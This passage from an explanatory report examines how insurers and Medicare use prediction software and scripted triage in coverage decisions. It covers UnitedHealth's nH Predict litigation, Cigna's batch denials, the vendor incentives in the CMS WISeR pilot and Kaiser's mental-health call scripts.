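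The subcommittee obtained internal documents showing how closely one insurer tracked such savings. In 2019 CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, calculated that refusing prior authorisation for inpatient facilities had saved more than $660 million the year before. It later tested a model built to approve as many requests as possible, and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should refuse. In 2021 CVS began using artificial intelligence to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. The documents show that CVS counted savings on care as well as on reviewers' time, though they don't show that any particular refusal was wrong.

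A shorter stay is not necessarily worse for the patient. The subcommittee's report cites studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving the hospital than people in traditional Medicare, but were no more likely to be readmitted, and in some studies were less likely. However, those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, and UnitedHealthcare's denials rose sharply after that.

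Taxpayers have not received the savings. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a projection that the government would spend $76 billion more that year on Medicare Advantage members than if they were in traditional Medicare.

### From a prediction to a denial

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court papers still call it naviHealth.

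The program compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients, according to the plaintiffs' account in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). It then estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists other outputs, including the physical function the patient may regain, the intensity of therapy, the help needed at home, the risk of readmission to hospital and where similar patients went when they left.

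A prediction like this can be accurate on average but wrong for many patients. If three similar patients stayed 10, 12 and 29 days, predicting their average of 17 days for each would be too long for two of them and 12 days too short for the third.

The prediction goes to a care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist. About 2,000 coordinators work for naviHealth. Some 460 handle prior authorisation, and 1,500 review the cases of patients already in a facility. The coordinator talks to the facility and the family, helps arrange home care or safety equipment, and uses the prediction to help set the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.

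About 122 physicians work as medical directors at naviHealth. A director is supposed to check the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. Among other things, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, and a skilled nursing facility must be the only practical place to get it. If the director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the insurer sends a notice that coverage is ending. The patient can appeal, pay for more days or leave.

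### What the two sides claim

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg in May 2022, went to hospital and later entered a facility, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) restates the allegations of his estate and the other plaintiffs. They claim that UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his care after about 19 days and most of the others' care after 8 to 14 days, and that it refused to cover any such care for one man. UnitedHealth denies that the program decided any of these cases.

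| Question | Plaintiffs' allegations | UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to refuse care? | nH Predict in practice, whoever signs | Only physician medical directors, case by case |
| What is the prediction for? | It dictates how long coverage lasts | It helps staff plan discharge and schedule reviews |
| Can coordinators depart from it? | No; they had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and the company disciplined or dismissed those who deviated | Yes; they set review dates by clinical judgement, and may approve care but not deny it |
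| Does it affect prior authorisation? | It contributed to refusals of admission | Directors never relied on it to refuse admission, and coordinators stopped using it for these requests in May 2023 |

Both accounts could be partly true. If coordinators can approve more days regardless of the program's prediction, they can override it and keep a patient's case from reaching the director. But a target that discourages them from exceeding the prediction would make them refer more cases to the directors. UnitedHealth could then truthfully say that only doctors refuse care, even though the prediction would have determined whose care the doctors reconsidered and when.

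Under the alleged 1% target, a coordinator could depart from a predicted stay of 16.6 days by only about four hours. If the company instead applied the target to the average of her cases, she could still give one patient an extra week, but only if others left early. Either version would weaken her ability to override the prediction without abolishing it. The plaintiffs have asked for the company's disciplinary records, which could show whether it enforced such a target.

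The 16.6-day figure comes from a naviHealth document in the Senate subcommittee's files about a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. The timing looks suspicious, but it would also fit UnitedHealth's account if the coordinator had scheduled a review for the predicted date and a doctor had then found that the patient no longer qualified. The patient was probably not a UnitedHealthcare member, because naviHealth only began this work for UnitedHealthcare around 1 July 2019.

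A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 is harder to reconcile with the company's position. Notes by an unidentified author under one slide describe a coordinator completing nH Predict while a patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement after discharge. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the program made admission decisions.

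### What appeals can and cannot show

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate" and that UnitedHealthcare uses it anyway because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary of the case by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it doesn't mean that 90% of all denials were wrong.

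Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the complaint's figures are consistent with the share of wrong denials being anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. At the rates it gives, patients appeal 2 of every 1,000 denials and win 1.8 on average. Nothing is known about the other 998. The number of wrong denials could therefore be as low as 1.8, if all 998 were right, or as high as 999.8, if all 998 were wrong.

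In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of those appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

The second expression also counts everyone who did not appeal. When few people appeal, the range is so wide that r is almost useless for judging denials as a whole.

As with the Australian reviews, people who appeal are not typical of everyone who was refused, so their reversal rate can't simply be applied to the rest. The health policy scholar Miranda Yaver, quoted by Connole in a trade digest, suggests requiring insurers to explain each reversal, because the cause may be a billing code error or a change in the patient's condition rather than a wrong decision. An insurer might also reverse a denial because defending it would cost too much.

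A better method is to have independent reviewers check a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this for 2019. The resulting 2022 report found that 13% of the prior-authorisation requests that insurers had denied met Medicare's rules, which suggests about 85,000 wrongful denials in 2019. This is a serious failure rate, but far below 90%. However, it covers all kinds of care, and the inspector general identified post-hospital stays in facilities as one of the areas most prone to wrongful denials.

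### The official figures on nursing-facility denials

The Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. Across all types of facility that care for people after a hospital stay, its refusal rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. Its refusal rate for all prior-authorisation requests barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the rise was not part of a general increase in refusals.

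The timing points to naviHealth, since 2022 was its first full year managing these admissions for UnitedHealthcare. It is weaker evidence against nH Predict, because UnitedHealthcare was also adopting other tools. In early 2021 the insurer tested a model that sorted requests into those that could be approved automatically and those that staff had to review. The minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and more refusals, and attributed the increase in refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model may have made reviews more accurate, but a tool that looks only for missed reasons to refuse will raise the refusal rate even if everything it finds is true. The subcommittee did not establish that software, rather than a clinician, had decided any of the refusals, and it called the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion had produced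 them.

The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), published in June, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. These insurers cover 29.3 million people, or about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals.

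naviHealth processed half of all the requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to the senators' July letter.

An 18% appeal rate makes these figures much more informative than the complaint's. With a at 0.18 and r at 0.95, and the same assumptions as before, between 17% and 99% of the refusals were wrong. To bring the minimum well below 17%, the insurers would have to show that many reversals followed from new documents or changes in the patients' health. They would also have to explain why this happened more often with skilled nursing facilities than with the two more intensive kinds of facility, for which insurers reversed only 36% and 43% of the appealed refusals, according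 to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

High reversal rates also predate naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare. The American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018) reported that insurers overturned 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016. The rate depends partly on how an insurer handles appeals. For long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the sickest of these patients, Elevance Health reversed 69% of appealed denials and CVS only 10%, according to an article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). CVS's lower rate could mean that it made better first decisions or that it was more stubborn on appeal.

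The inspector's figures do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict. They cover requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for such requests in May 2023. The Lokken plaintiffs, by contrast, mostly complain that coverage ended too soon after admission. naviHealth also refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, and UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either. If the company is right about where it uses the program, naviHealth can produce very high refusal rates without it. The cause might then be its criteria, training or incentives, which switching off the algorithm would not fix.

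Insurers can profit from refusals even when they lose almost every appeal. At the inspector's rates, 17 of every 100 refusals are reversed and 83 stand. If each of those 83 patients received a month of home visits instead of an average stay, the insurer would save about $1.06 million at traditional Medicare's prices. The savings would be smaller if some patients became sicker and returned to hospital. While an appeal is pending, a patient may have to wait in a hospital bed.

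### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna also faces a lawsuit over its doctors' role in denials, but its program, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. It checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for that test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't listed, the claim goes to a doctor as a proposed denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the doctors signed these denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

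At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. Nobody can open a patient's file in that time, let alone judge it. If the figure is right, the doctors reviewed the claims in name only, and the people who wrote the list made the decisions. Cigna has replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. Reviewing after treatment does reduce the medical risk, but a patient can still receive an unexpected bill.

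The available figures suggest that naviHealth's doctors have far more time. The 19 insurers refused about 13,500 requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, according to Awesome Capital. Given naviHealth's share of the requests and its refusal rate, its doctors would have made about 7,900 of those refusals. With 122 doctors, that is about 65 each in the month, or three per working day. Their workload was heavier than this, because they also had to decide the requests they approved, those for other facilities and all the referrals about patients already in a facility. The number of doctors also dates from 2026. But rushed signatures are not the main allegation against UnitedHealth, whose doctors could read each file properly and still have little influence on which patients' care came up for review.

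In 2025 a federal court in California let part of the case against Cigna, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, proceed. In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of about 3 million people. The request concerns who may join the case, not whether Cigna broke its promises to them.

### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

The Lokken case began in November 2023. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions. The court will therefore consider whether the company kept that promise, without deciding whether Lokken needed another week of therapy.

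A verdict might not show whether UnitedHealth's denials were medically correct. The company had promised that people would decide, so it could lose even if every patient was well enough to go home, and it could win despite many wrong denials if its doctors did make them.

The two sides spent much of 2026 arguing over documents. On 9 March a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs had asked for records on how naviHealth developed nH Predict, what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying the company and how it disciplined staff. The court then extended UnitedHealth's deadline to 29 April because some of the records went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In May it set a new deadline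 of 14 September for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether they can sue as a class (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

UnitedHealth also tried to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices a regulator has approved. It argued that it had not previously understood how the plaintiffs calculated their losses. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth filed a new answer to the complaint on 4 September. By then, two of the plaintiffs named in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Carol Clemens and William Hull, had died, and their estates were plaintiffs in their place. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced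 the doctors' judgement.

### Medicare's coverage rule and California's SB 1120

Since January 2024, federal rules have allowed a Medicare Advantage insurer to refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. Insurers may use their own criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established. They must also base each decision on the patient's circumstances. Medicare's administrators explained in a February 2024 memo that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

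Some insurers expected the rules to cost them money. Humana's finance chief told investors in January 2024 that the company expected to approve more inpatient requests as a result. But UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, slightly more than the 12.6% it refused in 2022. This comparison is rough because it sets one month against a whole year, and in 2022 Medicare was still relaxing some admission rules because of the pandemic. It doesn't suggest that the new rules reduced refusals, but they may have prevented a further rise.

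California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting clinician's recommendation. Software used in the review may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law applies to health plans that California regulates, but it probably does little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

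UnitedHealth says its doctors already make every decision to deny coverage, so by its account a law requiring this would change nothing. The requirement to consider the patient's history could do more, because a doctor cannot meet it by signing a batch of claims in seconds. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how long doctors spend on each case, how often they disagree with the software and what happens to those who do.

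Regulators don't routinely collect even simpler information. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each prior-authorisation request, including the type of care and the contractor involved, and find out why insurers reverse so many refusals. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on skilled nursing facilities. In their July letter, the two senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients already in a facility had received notices ending their coverage since 2023, how long they had been there, how many had appealed and how often they had won. They also asked how soon those who won received another notice. These figures would be more relevant to the Lokken case than anything published so far, because they concern the stage at which UnitedHealth says it still uses nH Predict.

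## Medicare's pilot that pays vendors from the savings

Medicare Advantage insurers routinely require prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, seldom did before 2026. That January, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing it in six states through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies review the requests, and CMS pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse one. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

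Each pilot state has one company. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. CMS chose states that it could compare with others, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

### Which services, and why

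CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists the services planned for the first year. They include steroid injections into the spine for pain, implants that stimulate nerves, fusion of neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. CMS later postponed two of the listed services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to treat narrowing of the lower spine, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Delays Prior Authorization for Two Services Under WISeR Model*.

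CMS looked for services that already had published coverage rules, that cost more than a review and that patients could safely wait for. It also looked for signs of fraud or overuse, which are clearest for skin substitutes. The HHS inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on them had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. An analysis by the health research group KFF, reported by Financial Express, found that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on WISeR services in 2024, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes. Average spending per skin-substitute service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Medicare could also reduce this spending by paying less for each product, without refusing anyone treatment.

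All the other services together cost about $2 billion. CMS's case against them is based less on fraud than on low-value care, meaning treatment that has little benefit or whose risks outweigh its benefit. Review can therefore protect patients as well as save money, since unnecessary surgery can cause complications. But an injection that does nothing for most patients may help some, so a reviewer has to judge each case.

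### From request to decision

Suppose a clinic in Ohio wants to give a woman a steroid injection for back pain. It sends her records to Innovaccer, either directly or through the contractor that handles Medicare claims there. Innovaccer checks that the pilot covers the patient, the clinic and the service. It then uses software and clinical staff to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules.

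Software may approve the request without a clinician seeing it. But the request for applications requires the company to have a clinician with relevant expertise review the case before refusing. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) repeats the requirement for a medical review. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. It can also give the injection anyway and bill Medicare, but the contractor will deny the claim. The clinic or the patient can then appeal. If the clinic never asks for approval, the company reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays, and a clinician must take part in that review too.

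Formally, these clinicians have more power than Australia's assessors, because they can reject the software's recommendation. But if the software approves the easy cases, they see only the rest, which may bias them towards refusal. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics also fear automation bias, especially because reviewers have heavy workloads. The participant guide sets no minimum time for the review. The clinicians' employers earn money from a case only if the clinician refuses it.

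### What the company earns

For each refusal that counts, CMS pays

B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q.

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area for a visit that included the service, minus the patient's share. D is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. Q is the quality adjustment, which is 1, 0.95 or 0.90.

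The 25% share is official, but CMS calculates the benchmark separately for each service and area. If the benchmark is $2,000, D is 3% and the company gets full marks for quality, it receives $485 per refusal. As in the earlier cost model, software is assumed to cost $2 per case and a person's review another $60.

| Decision and outcome | Payment | Review cost | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves | $0 | $2 | −$2 |
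| Correct refusal stands | $485 | $62 | $423 |
| Wrongful refusal stands | $485 | $62 | $423 |
| Clinic wins an appeal | $0 | $62 | −$62 |
| Company approves after a second full review | $0 | $124 | −$124 |

The company earns the same amount from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one if the refusal stands. Even if every reversal required a second full review, the company would earn more by refusing a request than by approving it as long as at least 23% of such refusals stood. In the inspector general's figures on nursing facilities, about 83% of insurers' refusals stood, because few patients appealed.

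This calculation doesn't show that any company refuses care on purpose. But *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes a warning from CMS's own actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

### Whether the safeguards correct the incentive

CMS audits the companies' decisions and gives each a quality score based on accuracy and timeliness. A score of 85% or more earns full payment, a score from 60% to 84% cuts payment by 5%, and a lower score cuts it by 10%. These penalties are too small to offset the gain from extra refusals. In the example, a company that makes 1,000 correct refusals receives $485,000. If it adds 200 wrongful refusals that stand and its score falls below 60%, it receives $436.50 for each of 1,200 refusals, or $523,800. After $12,000 in extra review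 costs, it is still $26,800 better off.

A fine for each wrongful refusal could work, but it would have to be large because auditors can check only some cases. The company gains $425 by wrongly refusing a request instead of approving it. If auditors checked 2% of refusals (an invented figure) and caught every error in that sample, the fine would have to exceed $21,250 for each one caught.

The stronger penalties are outside the payment formula. CMS can withhold payments altogether, demand a corrective action plan or expel the company. A company that could lose several years of income has good reason to avoid expulsion, if it believes the threat. But expelling it would be awkward for CMS because each state has only one reviewer.

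CMS also argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the design rewards getting the first decision right. A company receives at most one payment for the same patient, service and clinic, however often the clinic resubmits, and it pays for every review. This does discourage refusals that the company expects to reverse. But the same company also decides the resubmission, and in the example it loses $485 if it approves it.

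CMS also takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds. But an appeal is possible only after the clinic has given the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, so someone must first risk paying the whole bill. A patient who can't take that risk never gets to appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

The limit on repeat payments also expires after 120 days, and CMS treats a later attempt by the clinic as a new request. Under the guide's rules, the company apparently keeps the payment for its first refusal even if it approves the second request. Medicare would then pay for the treatment after paying a company for preventing it. The formula also leaves out what Medicare spends on alternatives, such as surgery for a patient who couldn't get an injection, although CMS says it may monitor their use.

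From July 2026 the companies were due to exempt clinics that made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved. The exemption spares reliable clinics a lot of paperwork. But a company earns nothing from an exempt clinic, and its own decisions determine which clinics reach 90%.

A simpler remedy would be to pay the same fee for every review, whatever the result. CMS already does something similar with its ordinary contractors, which it pays for prepayment reviews based on what the reviews cost (Senate record on congress.wiki, 2026). A contractor paid this way might work slowly or carelessly, but it wouldn't lose money by approving a request.

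### The first results

Much of what is known about the first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the pilot's present design. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of CMS records that EFF released in September 2026. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites a Washington Post investigation in which officials and the company estimated that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt.

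These numbers do not show how many refusals were wrong. Some requests may have been wasteful, and clinics new to the process may have left out documents. The numbers also do not show that the clinicians' reviews were a formality. Ten full-time clinicians could spend about 15 minutes on each of 20,000 cases over three months, but nobody can tell how long the reviews took without knowing how many reviewers the companies employed. Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. That could be true even with a high refusal rate, if its clinicians refuse many of the remaining requests.

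The evidence of delay is much stronger. One request waited 83 days for an answer. CMS sent four of the six companies requests for information or corrective action plans, according to EFF. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that Virtix had to submit such a plan for missing the 72-hour limit. CMS can identify a late answer from its timestamp, but someone has to reread the file to find a wrongful refusal.

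CMS left little time to prepare, announcing the pilot in June 2025 and launching it the following January. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was finished. That would have temporarily protected patients in Ohio from wrongful refusals, but it would also have let through any waste. Even so, Ohio clinics complained in March of long waits and patients in pain.

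The best evidence on the volume of care comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the Journal of the American Medical Association, as reported in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared changes in the six pilot states with changes elsewhere, so that a nationwide trend would not distort the result. From January to June 2026, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget reports that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the fall.

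The fall could include treatments that companies refused, that patients were still waiting for, and that doctors no longer thought worth requesting. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". No published study has measured how these patients' health changed, how often companies reversed their refusals, or how much Medicare saved after paying the companies and covering alternative treatments.

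### Complaints, the agency's defence and Congress

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. CBS News reports that in February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later. In Washington, back pain left the veteran Michael Edgerly unable to walk. Virtix refused his injection, and getting it approved took another four weeks, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The later approval suggests that either the first refusal was wrong or his file was incomplete, and in both cases he spent those weeks in pain. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that doctors at the University of Washington said the pilot had moved work and costs onto their staff. The savings that CMS shares with the companies don't account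 for those costs.

Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, says it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". An evaluation of CMS's earlier prior-authorisation programme for routine ambulance trips found that the programme did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare had refused to cover some patients' trips. This is evidence that prior authorisation needn't harm patients, but being refused an ambulance trip is different from being refused a treatment, and CMS itself describes paying reviewers from the savings as a new approach.

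In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Representative Suzan DelBene has sponsored a bill to roll back the pilot. In September she called a committee vote to make the administration release more documents, but Republicans defeated it, according to Drudge Retort's *Trump Admin Using AI to Deny Medical Care for Seniors*. EFF released more records in October. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) called for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions.

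CMS may extend the pilot to care that is more urgent. In an internal planning document from June 2025, it considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. That month, CMS told applicants it wanted to avoid services where delay could endanger patients, and gave cancer care as an example of treatment that prior authorisation might hinder.

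## Kaiser Permanente's mental-health triage: scripts before AI

In Northern California, Kaiser Permanente has taken licensed therapists off most first calls from people seeking mental health care. Call-centre staff now handle these calls using a script, without AI. Kaiser, a non-profit based in Oakland, is both an insurer and a provider, so it collects the premiums and employs the therapists. It also pays for the hospital stay if triage misses a suicidal caller, but it pays nothing when a caller gives up on getting care.

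### From a therapist's judgement to a script

Until January 2024, new patients who phoned Kaiser spoke to a triage clinician, either a licensed psychologist, social worker or family therapist. The fullest account of how this changed is in a complaint that the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025), which represents Kaiser's therapists, sent to California's Department of Managed Health Care. In a call that usually took 10 to 15 minutes, the clinician took a brief history, asked about self-harm and violence, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. This could be a trip to an emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, an ordinary appointment within ten business days, or a referral to an addiction clinic or an outside provider. The clinician could also listen for warning signs in the caller's tone and speech. New triage clinicians generally needed about a year to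 become fully competent.

Kaiser now sends mental-health triage calls to telephone service representatives, who need only a high school diploma. A call typically lasts less than three minutes. The representative reads the caller one to four questions, depending on the answers. The adult script begins with a question about thoughts of hurting oneself or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days", then covers anxiety and depression.

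If a caller reports such thoughts, the representative must transfer the call at once to a regional centre, where a licensed therapist takes over the triage. Since April 2025 representatives have also been able to book urgent appointments themselves, for example when a caller reports feeling worse. They give most other callers an ordinary first appointment or refer them to an outside provider or a structured programme. The union says no clinician checks these choices. A caller given an ordinary appointment may therefore wait two weeks after the call for a first assessment by a licensed person.

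California law lets unlicensed staff ask callers questions on behalf of licensed staff, but forbids them to use the answers to assess a patient's condition or decide when the patient needs to be seen. Kaiser says licensed clinicians make all triage decisions, which is true for the callers whom representatives transfer. But a caller who answers no to the question about self-harm gets an ordinary appointment without speaking to a clinician, so the people who wrote the script have in effect decided that she can wait. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, agrees with the union that a licensed professional must decide the level of care. Kaiser could reply that its representatives only book appointments, and that a clinician makes the decision at the first one.

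### The online questionnaire

Since late 2023, patients with non-urgent anxiety or depression have also been able to use an online form called an E-Visit. It has 15 multiple-choice questions from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, two standard questionnaires that measure the severity of depression and anxiety. In a second complaint, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) included screenshots from four E-Visits with different levels of symptoms.

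| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the E-Visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps and classes, or contacting the clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

Meru Health offers a 12-week app programme that includes up to four video sessions with a therapist. The form offered this programme both to a patient with mild symptoms and to one with scores about twice as high. The patient with the highest possible scores could choose a Kaiser therapist, but the form gave no advice on how soon to see one.

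Kaiser's form leaves out one of the PHQ-9's nine questions, the one about thoughts of death or self-harm. Instead, the opening page tells people with such thoughts to phone their local clinic. A patient who skips that instruction can answer every question honestly without ever mentioning being suicidal.

Kaiser has said on its website that a professional reviews patients' E-Visit answers and replies within four hours. But timestamps on the union's screenshots show that the recommendations appeared instantly. A clinician might read the answers later, but by then the patient may already have booked a service or decided not to.

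In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract fight over AI*, Kaiser said the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that therapists and union representatives helped develop it. Kaiser also said the form is only one way to get care, and that every screen shows a phone number for a live person. The phone number is a safeguard for patients who know they need more help, but it does less for those who trust the recommendation. The person who answers may also be a representative with a script.

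### How much of this is confirmed

In the most serious case in the union's first complaint, a woman phoned Kaiser about a week after attempting suicide. When the representative asked about the last five days, she said no, and got an ordinary appointment for more than a week later. Within minutes of meeting her, the therapist placed her on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and she was hospitalized that day. The representative may have followed the script correctly. Kaiser could have prevented this particular mistake by asking about the last month, but a trained clinician could have asked a follow-up question that wasn't in the script.

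Therapists reported more than 70 examples of harm or poor care between January and July 2025. The union says thousands of people go through the system each week, so the reported cases are a tiny share of the calls. But therapists can report only the mistakes they come across, and they never meet the patients who give up on getting care. The union also has no comparable count from the years when therapists did triage, and therapists miss suicidal callers too. Kaiser could test the effect of the change by counting how many patients given ordinary appointments turned out to need urgent care, before and after January 2024.

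The reduction in triage staff is easier to establish. NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* reports that Kaiser moved one triage clinician, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, to other duties in May 2025, and that the triage team in Walnut Creek shrank from nine to three. Harimandir Khalsa, one of the three, told Romeo that as many as a third of her daily calls are from people who have struggled to get suitable care. (Romeo's article appeared in Capital & Main, which discloses that it receives money from the union.) That proportion is worrying, but if representatives now handle the simple calls, it would have risen even if no more patients were struggling than before.

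Kaiser says it has nearly doubled its mental health workforce in Northern California over a decade, according to Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies*. But Kaiser can hire more therapists to treat patients while removing therapists from phone triage. It also says it now consistently meets the state's limits on waiting times, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. But as with the Australian waiting times, an urgent case wrongly booked as an ordinary one could still count as on time.

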